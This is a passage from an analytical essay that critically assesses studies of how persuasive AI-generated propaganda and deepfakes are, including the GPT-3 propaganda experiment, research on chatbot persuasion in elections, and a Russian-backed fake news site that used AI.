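The researchers also tried better prompts. The original propaganda contained typos and grammatical errors, so they corrected these in the examples. They also gave GPT-3 a thesis statement they had written themselves instead of an excerpt from the original. Agreement rose to 46.4%, again not statistically distinguishable from 47.4%.

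The 52.7% figure warrants more caution. To get it, the researchers took the articles from the edited prompts and kept, for each topic, whichever of the three had produced the most agreement. An article's score depends partly on its quality and partly on who happened to read it, so the top scorer of three was probably somewhat lucky and would tend to do worse with new readers.

By a rough calculation, luck probably accounts for at most a third of the gain from picking the best article. Each topic had seven articles: the original, three from the first prompts and three from the edited ones. If the researchers divided readers evenly, each article had about 390 readers and its score had a standard error of about 2.5 points. Among three equally persuasive articles, the highest score would exceed the average by about 2 points through luck alone. The actual gain was 6.3 points, so a fairer figure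 would be 50% or 51%.

The usual remedy is to choose the best article using half of the respondents and measure its effect on the other half. The paper's main text doesn't mention any such correction.

In a newsletter review that reused the paper's title, *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, the psychologist Tom Stafford rejects this comparison because discarding the articles that did worst has to raise the average. That is true, but the result is still meaningful, because a propagandist can find better articles by testing them on readers. A bigger problem is that the researchers compared the best of GPT-3's three attempts with a single human article, when a human writer with three attempts might also have done better.

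*The Disinformation Machine* attributes the "nearly 53 percent" to editing the prompts and discarding articles that missed the point, which makes the figure sound easier to reach than it was. Anyone can identify such articles by reading them, but reaching 52.7% required knowing which articles had worked best on respondents.

### From agreement to persuasion

Stafford otherwise praises the study's methods, including the preregistration and shared data, and is 90% sure that he would get the same result if he repeated the experiment. His main objection is to calling the result persuasion. Respondents who are asked whether a claim is true just after reading that it is may think "I guess I agree it might be" and move on. People in the comparison condition had read nothing, so they had no claim to repeat. Some of the 23-point rise may therefore come from people repeating what they had just read.

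A study could show some respondents the claim without an article to estimate how much people were echoing it rather than being persuaded. The published results can't settle this, because articles that failed to state the claim should do worse in either case.

Echoing would affect the human and GPT-3 articles about equally, so the two would still be close, but the 83% figure is less certain. If 10 points of each rise were repetition, the gap would still be 3.9 points, but GPT-3 would have produced 9.1 points of real persuasion against 13.0 for the originals, or 70% as much.

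The choice of topics also made the propaganda more persuasive. Few Americans have firm views on medical supplies in Syria, and Goldstein told Stanford HAI that AI propaganda might move opinions less on something like a voter's preferred candidate. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), by other researchers, used policies on which people had weak prior opinions because any influence would be easier to detect. An effect close to 19 points is unlikely on abortion or a presidential vote.

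Respondents also answered immediately after reading, so the experiment could not show how long the effect lasted. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that the effects of both AI and human persuaders decayed substantially within months. Those effects came from conversations, and there is no obvious reason why the effect of one short article should last longer.

The survey showed people the article, but most people online would never see it. At the rates in the experiment, an original article with 500 readers would change about 115 answers, while a GPT-3 article with 1,000 readers would change about 191. In this example, doubling the audience matters far more than the difference in quality. Goldstein made a similar point to Hanks, saying that realistic articles have limited impact if they appear on news sites that nobody visits.

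These problems add to the general doubts about survey answers, and they make the experiment weak evidence of how much propaganda changes opinion in the real world. They matter less for the comparison between GPT-3 and the propagandists, because respondents read both kinds of article under the same conditions.

The thesis statements are a more serious problem for that comparison, because they could favour GPT-3. Some of the original articles made several points, and the researchers had to decide which was the main one. They then asked GPT-3 to make that point and scored every article by whether readers agreed with it. If they misread an original, it was scored on a claim that was not its main point, while GPT-3's articles were still scored on the claim GPT-3 had been asked to make. The problem is greatest for the edited prompts, because they contained the exact sentence that respondents later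 rated.

Goldstein and colleagues saw the difficulty and compared the articles in other ways. They asked whether each article seemed trustworthy, whether its purpose was to report facts or to convince, whether it was well written, and whether the author's first language seemed to be English. GPT-3's articles did at least as well as the originals on every question. Goldstein and colleagues acknowledge that the standard was low, since only 38.7% of respondents found the original propaganda trustworthy and 52.4% thought it well written.

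These checks are good evidence that GPT-3's articles could appear alongside existing propaganda without looking worse. They don't rule out the possible bias, because an article can be credible and fluent without convincing anyone of its main point. Asking people unconnected with the study to write the thesis statements would have been a more direct test.

### An old model and a lower bound

GPT-3 was well out of date by the time the paper appeared in February 2024. The survey took place eleven months before the release of ChatGPT, which *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) treats as the start of widespread use of conversational models. Stamos and Grossman previewed the results at a webinar in April 2023, and in June *AI Can Make You Believe Russian Propaganda* (Washington Monthly, 2023) reported that more powerful systems had come out since the study.

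Goldstein and colleagues give two reasons why their estimates may be a lower bound on what language models can do. The first is that they expected newer models such as GPT-4 to be at least as persuasive, and later tests have mostly supported this. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), persuasiveness increases with model size, and AI systems can match human experts at writing static text.

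Their second reason is that respondents read only one article on a topic. A propagandist with a language model could cheaply produce many articles that tell the same story in different words. Readers would see the story repeatedly, and the varied wording would make the articles seem to come from unconnected people, which would make them harder to trace. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

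The estimates are probably a lower bound on how well AI can write propaganda compared with people, but they are not a lower bound on how much a real campaign would change opinion. Participants had to read the text and answer questions immediately, which pushes the measured effect up. In the paper, Tomz and his coauthors wrote that their estimates "may represent a lower bound". In the later policy brief, this became the stronger claim that the experiment "likely underestimates the persuasive potential" of language models, with no mention of why it might overestimate their effect.

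Much of the disagreement about the study's importance is over whether the work of writing ever limited propagandists. Goldstein told Hanks that propagandists with a language model no longer need to be fluent in the audience's language or hire many writers. Stafford doubts that the effort of producing low-quality text limits propaganda much, and expects more harm from false identities and communities. The two views overlap, because Goldstein and colleagues also suggest that propagandists could use the money they save to create fake accounts and news sites. *Generative propaganda*, a study of a state-backed campaign, provides some evidence that cheaper writing matters in practice. It found that AI tools helped the campaign publish more articles on a wider range of subjects.

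In the paper, Tomz and his co-authors therefore favour better detection of the fake accounts and sites that deliver propaganda, which works whether a person or a machine wrote the text. In the policy brief, they ask governments, platforms and researchers to take the risk seriously but do not propose a particular law. They also call for tests of newer models, chatbots that argue back, and AI-generated audio.

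## Tomz's public views on AI and democracy, and later evidence

In November 2023, three months before the propaganda study appeared, Tomz co-authored a broader warning. Feuerriegel, DiResta and colleagues (2023) argued in *Research can help to tackle AI-generated disinformation* that AI changes disinformation in four ways. Propagandists can produce many versions of the same false story. They can make a fake image in seconds, which used to take hours or days. They no longer need professional skills, which "may democratize the troll farm". And they can tailor messages to audiences whose language and culture they barely know. Tomz was willing to sign the comment, but he was one of seven authors, so the wording may not be his.

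Most of the comment deals with remedies. People have often judged a text or picture by its flaws, such as grammatical errors or misplaced shadows. As AI removes those flaws, Feuerriegel and colleagues expect people to rely more on outside cues, such as the publisher or a watermark. They want researchers to find such outside cues that are hard to fake.

They acknowledge weaknesses in each remedy. Malicious users won't label their own fakes, detection tools sometimes flag genuine content, and watermarks require many companies to cooperate. Limiting model size might achieve little, because existing models may already write well enough. They end by calling for causal evaluations of how AI content affects perceptions and behaviour, the kind of work Tomz does.

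In his May 2024 interview with Stanford HAI, Tomz was most worried about deepfakes, which are AI-generated or AI-altered video, audio or images in which people appear to say or do things they didn't. "Deepfakes are probably more persuasive than text, more likely to go viral," he said, and he thought them more plausible than a written paragraph. He recalled that on the day he gave a talk in Taiwan about AI propaganda, the *Taipei Times* reported that the Chinese government was using AI-generated posts to influence voters there and in the United States.

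In the article, the reporter also paraphrases Tomz as saying that small effects can matter because elections are often decided on the margins. The reporter predicts, without attributing the claim to him, that GPT-4 will write more persuasive propaganda than GPT-3, though Tomz and his co-authors had written something similar in their paper.

In a public lecture in Abu Dhabi on 17 November 2025, Tomz argued that AI "could pose significant threats to democracy" by making misleading texts and deepfake videos easier to create and spread, according to the abstract, NYUAD Institute's *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat to Democracy?* (2025). In an interview for *Does AI pose a Threat to Democracy* (2025), an article in the student newspaper The Gazelle, he advised readers to be vigilant in looking for reputable information. The article's gloomier passages, including the question of whether true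 democracy will survive, come from the student writer, not Tomz.

All these statements concern people who use AI to mislead voters, whereas Tomz's newest project is about what the public thinks of AI. In August 2026 he and the computer scientist Diyi Yang won a $100,000 grant to build CrossInterviewer, an AI tool that will interview people in English and Chinese and adapt its questions to their answers, according to Stanford HAI's *New Stanford Grants Tackle AI's Impact on Global Security and Geopolitics* (2026). They want to learn why people in China are so much more enthusiastic about AI than people in the United States, how workers in the two countries feel about using it in their jobs, and whether people want developers to release their models for anyone to download.

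### Voters and candidates who use deepfakes

The Abu Dhabi lecture drew on two experiments, the GPT-3 study and a newer one on deepfakes in American campaigns. According to the abstract, AI-generated videos "would erode faith in elections", but most voters would not punish politicians for using fake videos to attack opponents. The Gazelle adds that voters were more lenient towards a candidate who used deepfakes after the other side had. Tomz told the newspaper that Americans' confidence in elections was already low, especially among Republicans, and that "the treatment about deepfakes causes it to fall even farther". He thought confidence might start from a higher level in a country where people trust elections more.

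Tomz does not appear to have published a paper on this experiment. Stanford's list of his publications includes the 2023 comment and the GPT-3 study but nothing on deepfakes. This account is based on a lecture abstract and a student's article, neither of which gives the sample size, question wording or effect sizes.

Without those figures, "most voters would not punish" is hard to interpret. As with requests for foreign help, a small minority of defectors could still decide a close race. The finding that retaliation reduces the penalty implies that at least some voters impose one.

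The leniency towards retaliation may be the most worrying result. Suppose a fake video gains a candidate g votes. It costs p votes if the candidate was the first to use one, and a smaller number, q, if the opponent was. Whenever

q < g < p

neither candidate wants to start, but each has a reason to respond. One reckless candidate is then enough to bring both sides to use deepfakes, and a candidate might also get the lower penalty by falsely accusing the opponent of having started. Candidates can still decline to retaliate. In the campaign for the 2026 midterm elections, The Express Tribune (2026) reported, Jon Ossoff's campaign was asked, days after a deepfake ad ran, whether it would commit to not using deepfakes that fabricate opponents' words, and it said yes.

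Better-documented research supports the finding that voters are lenient. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2024) reports three preregistered studies with more than 7,600 Americans. In the first, about 68% said that using deepfakes for negative campaigning violated political norms. In the third, 4,451 Democrats, Republicans and independents either read about deceptive uses of AI by one party's candidates or read nothing. Partisans recognised their own side's conduct as a violation but liked their party no less. Independents and supporters of the other party didn't lower their ratings either, and further tests ruled out any substantial change.

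This resembles Tomz's earlier finding that most partisans would stick with a candidate who sought foreign help. But Jungherr and colleagues measured opinions of parties, which are probably harder to change than opinions of a candidate. A loyal Democrat could keep the same opinion of the party and still refuse to vote for a Democrat who faked a video.

The two sets of results conflict on faith in elections. In their second study, of 1,985 people, Jungherr and colleagues found that reading about deceptive AI had no significant effect on whether people thought elections were fair. They concede that the study may understate the effect of repeated or vivid exposure, because respondents read only short descriptions. Tomz may also have asked a different question, since people can doubt the security of an election without thinking it unfair. For now the null result deserves more weight, because Jungherr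 and colleagues have published their methods and data.

They did find a backlash against AI itself. Among people who read about deceptive uses of AI in campaigns, 38% agreed that the development and use of powerful AI should stop immediately, compared with 29% of those who read nothing about AI in campaigns. Voters who are angry about a deepfake may therefore blame the technology rather than the politician.

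Voters may also discount the videos. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* describes research by a political consultants' association in which AI disclaimers made voters more distrustful of the videos that carried them. This distrust reduces g, the gain from using a fake, but does not penalize the candidate. The effect applies only to campaigns that disclose their use of AI.

### Are deepfakes more persuasive than text?

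Tomz said that deepfakes were "probably" more persuasive than text, and later experiments justify his caution. In *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, Dan (2025) tested fake scandals about sex, corruption and prejudice on 2,085 people. Fake videos substantially damaged a politician's reputation, while text-only fakes did not. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations*, reports a study led by Michael Hameleers in which deepfakes reduced support for politicians even when viewers suspected the footage was fake. If that is right, teaching people to spot deepfakes will not fully protect the politicians they target.

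Fact-checking seems to help somewhat. Dan found that it reduced the harm, and Hameleers found that it did not remove all of it.

Other studies have found little or no advantage for video. The largest, described in WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, involved two experiments with 5,724 people in the autumn of 2020. A deepfake about Senator Elizabeth Warren worsened attitudes towards her slightly more than fake audio or a fake news story did, but the difference was not significant. The deepfake was also not significantly more damaging than an ordinary attack ad. An Irish study described in PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* also found that deepfakes were not consistently more effective than the same misinformation in writing.

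One objection is that deepfakes have improved since 2020. TechBuzz News (2026) reports a Utah Valley University study in which nearly 60% of people who watched a deepfake thought it was real and only 16% correctly identified it as fake, a lower rate than in the university's 2024 study. The deepfakes also changed opinions about as much as authentic videos did. These results support Tomz's point about plausibility, but the study compared deepfakes with authentic videos, not with text. Even if better technology makes a deepfake as convincing as real footage, its advantage over text still depends on how much more persuasive real footage is than text. The Warren experiment gives some reason to doubt that this difference is always large.

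The subject probably matters more than the format. A video of a politician taking a bribe looks like proof, whereas readers of an article have only the writer's word for it. There is no comparable footage to fake for a claim such as the one in the GPT-3 study that sanctions on Iran and Russia helped the United States control European businesses. Tomz's claim is therefore more convincing for personal scandals than for arguments about policy. These experiments showed people the material directly, so they do not test his other claim, that deepfakes are more likely to go viral.

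### Newer models, articles and conversations

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* links model size to persuasiveness, which suggests that newer models do better than GPT-3 at writing single persuasive pieces. Part of the improvement may just be reliability, since a newer model would rarely miss the point of an article, as GPT-3 did twice. But dropping those two articles raised agreement by only about two points, so any larger improvement would have to come from better arguments or prose.

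Conversations are different because the system can answer each person's objections. In December 2025 David Rand, a Cornell researcher, circulated the abstracts of two large studies of AI dialogue he had co-written (Rand (2025), in *AI political persuasion papers in Nature+Science*). In the *Science* study, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. Post-training, which is further training after a model has learned from large amounts of text, increased persuasiveness by as much as 51% (from 10 points to about 15, for example). Changes to the prompt increased it by as much as 27%. Model size and personalisation made less difference.

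So newer models may well be more persuasive, but their size is probably not the main reason. This makes it harder to limit the risk by restricting only the largest models, because a propagandist might gain more by training a smaller one to persuade. The results also weaken the 2023 comment's argument that personalisation could make disinformation more persuasive. The models seemed to persuade by supplying a lot of information quickly. The methods that made them more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

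The study in *Nature*, by Hause Lin and colleagues, bears on Goldstein's caution that AI propaganda might do less to change people's choice of candidate. Participants talked to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American presidential election, the 2025 Canadian election or the 2025 Polish presidential election. The conversations changed candidate preferences more than traditional video advertisements typically do. The models again relied on factual claims and evidence, some of it false. In all three countries, models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims.

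These results are more alarming than anything in the GPT-3 study, but they concern conversations with chatbots rather than propaganda articles. The researchers assigned people to have these conversations. Outside an experiment, a voter has to choose to discuss an election with a chatbot that is campaigning for someone, while an article or video can appear in a feed without the voter looking for it. The *Nature* and *Science* studies therefore provide little evidence about whether a newer model would write a better propaganda article.

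### A Russian-backed site that switched to AI

The best evidence of what propagandists do with AI comes from DC Weekly, a fake American news site that belonged to a Russian influence operation. *Generative propaganda*, by Morgan Wack and colleagues, examined 22,889 articles the site published between April and November 2023. Until 20 September, the site mostly copied stories word for word from outlets such as The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. Then it began using AI to rewrite other outlets' stories. The operators carelessly published some of the model's notes, including one that named GPT-3 and others that described the political slant they had asked for.

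After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day. Output had dropped in the two months before, so *Generative propaganda* makes the comparison with the busier period before that drop. Wack and colleagues concede that other things may have changed at the same time. Crediting the increase to cheaper writing is also somewhat odd, since copying an article costs almost nothing. AI probably helped in other ways, as the operators used it to score stories for importance, translate Russian material, and give a hostile slant to reports from mainstream outlets.

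The evidence that the site covered more subjects is also mixed. Wack and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how much of each article dealt with each of 28 topics. They then calculated each article's entropy, which is zero if the article has one topic and higher if it mixes several. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, which shows that individual articles mixed more topics, but not necessarily that the site as a whole covered more. A site that published 28 articles, each on a different topic, would score zero. The wider range of sources is better evidence that the site covered more subjects.

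To test persuasion, the researchers showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten after. Both sets substantially increased agreement with the articles' claims. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but not significantly so, and respondents found the site equally credible in both periods. These results support the GPT-3 study using propaganda from a real operation. As in that study, respondents may partly have repeated a claim they had just read.

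The AI-written articles probably served to make DC Weekly look like a real newspaper, and persuasion may not have been their main purpose. The site's successes were more than a dozen carefully crafted false stories, mostly about corruption in Ukraine. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of Congress, repeated one about President Zelensky buying luxury yachts. That appearance of a real newspaper is a problem for the remedy in the 2023 comment, because readers who checked a story's source would have found a busy news site with a professional layout and invented journalists.

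### Are the fears overstated?

*Don't Panic Yet*, a review of the evidence on generative AI and elections, argues that the feared effects did not occur in 2024 and that traditional sources of influence mattered more. Among its reasons are that mass persuasion is difficult, that propagandists struggle to reach the people they want to influence, and that AI-driven microtargeting has had limited success in campaigns. The Hackenburg study's results on personalisation fit the last reason.

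Tomz's point about close elections is a partial answer. If a share r of voters see a piece of propaganda and a share s of those switch from one candidate to the other, the margin changes by

2 × r × s

If 5% of voters see it and 2% of them switch, the margin changes by 0.2 percentage points. In an election with five million voters, that is 10,000 votes. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. An effect of this size would be nearly impossible to detect in the results, so the absence of visible effects in 2024 does not rule it out.

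The arithmetic is right, but it applies to anything that affects a few thousand votes. Voided ballots could also decide a race that close, and Tomz published research in 2003 on how voting equipment affects their number. Propaganda for one side may also cancel out propaganda for the other. The argument shows that AI could decide an occasional election, but not that AI matters more than the many other things that could. *Don't Panic Yet* is probably right about most elections so far. Its evidence is weaker for persuasive chatbots, since few voters in 2024 are likely to have discussed their choice with a system trained to change it.

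Loss of confidence in elections is a separate danger because it can happen even if no fake persuades anyone. If Tomz's deepfake result holds up, learning about deepfakes may be enough to lower people's trust, so public warnings about them could do some of the same damage. Another 2025 paper, which has the same title as the DC Weekly study, *Generative propaganda*, gives a further reason for care. Based on interviews in Taiwan and India, it concludes that the word "deepfakes" has an outsized influence on which threats people fighting propaganda expect and which countermeasures they prioritize.
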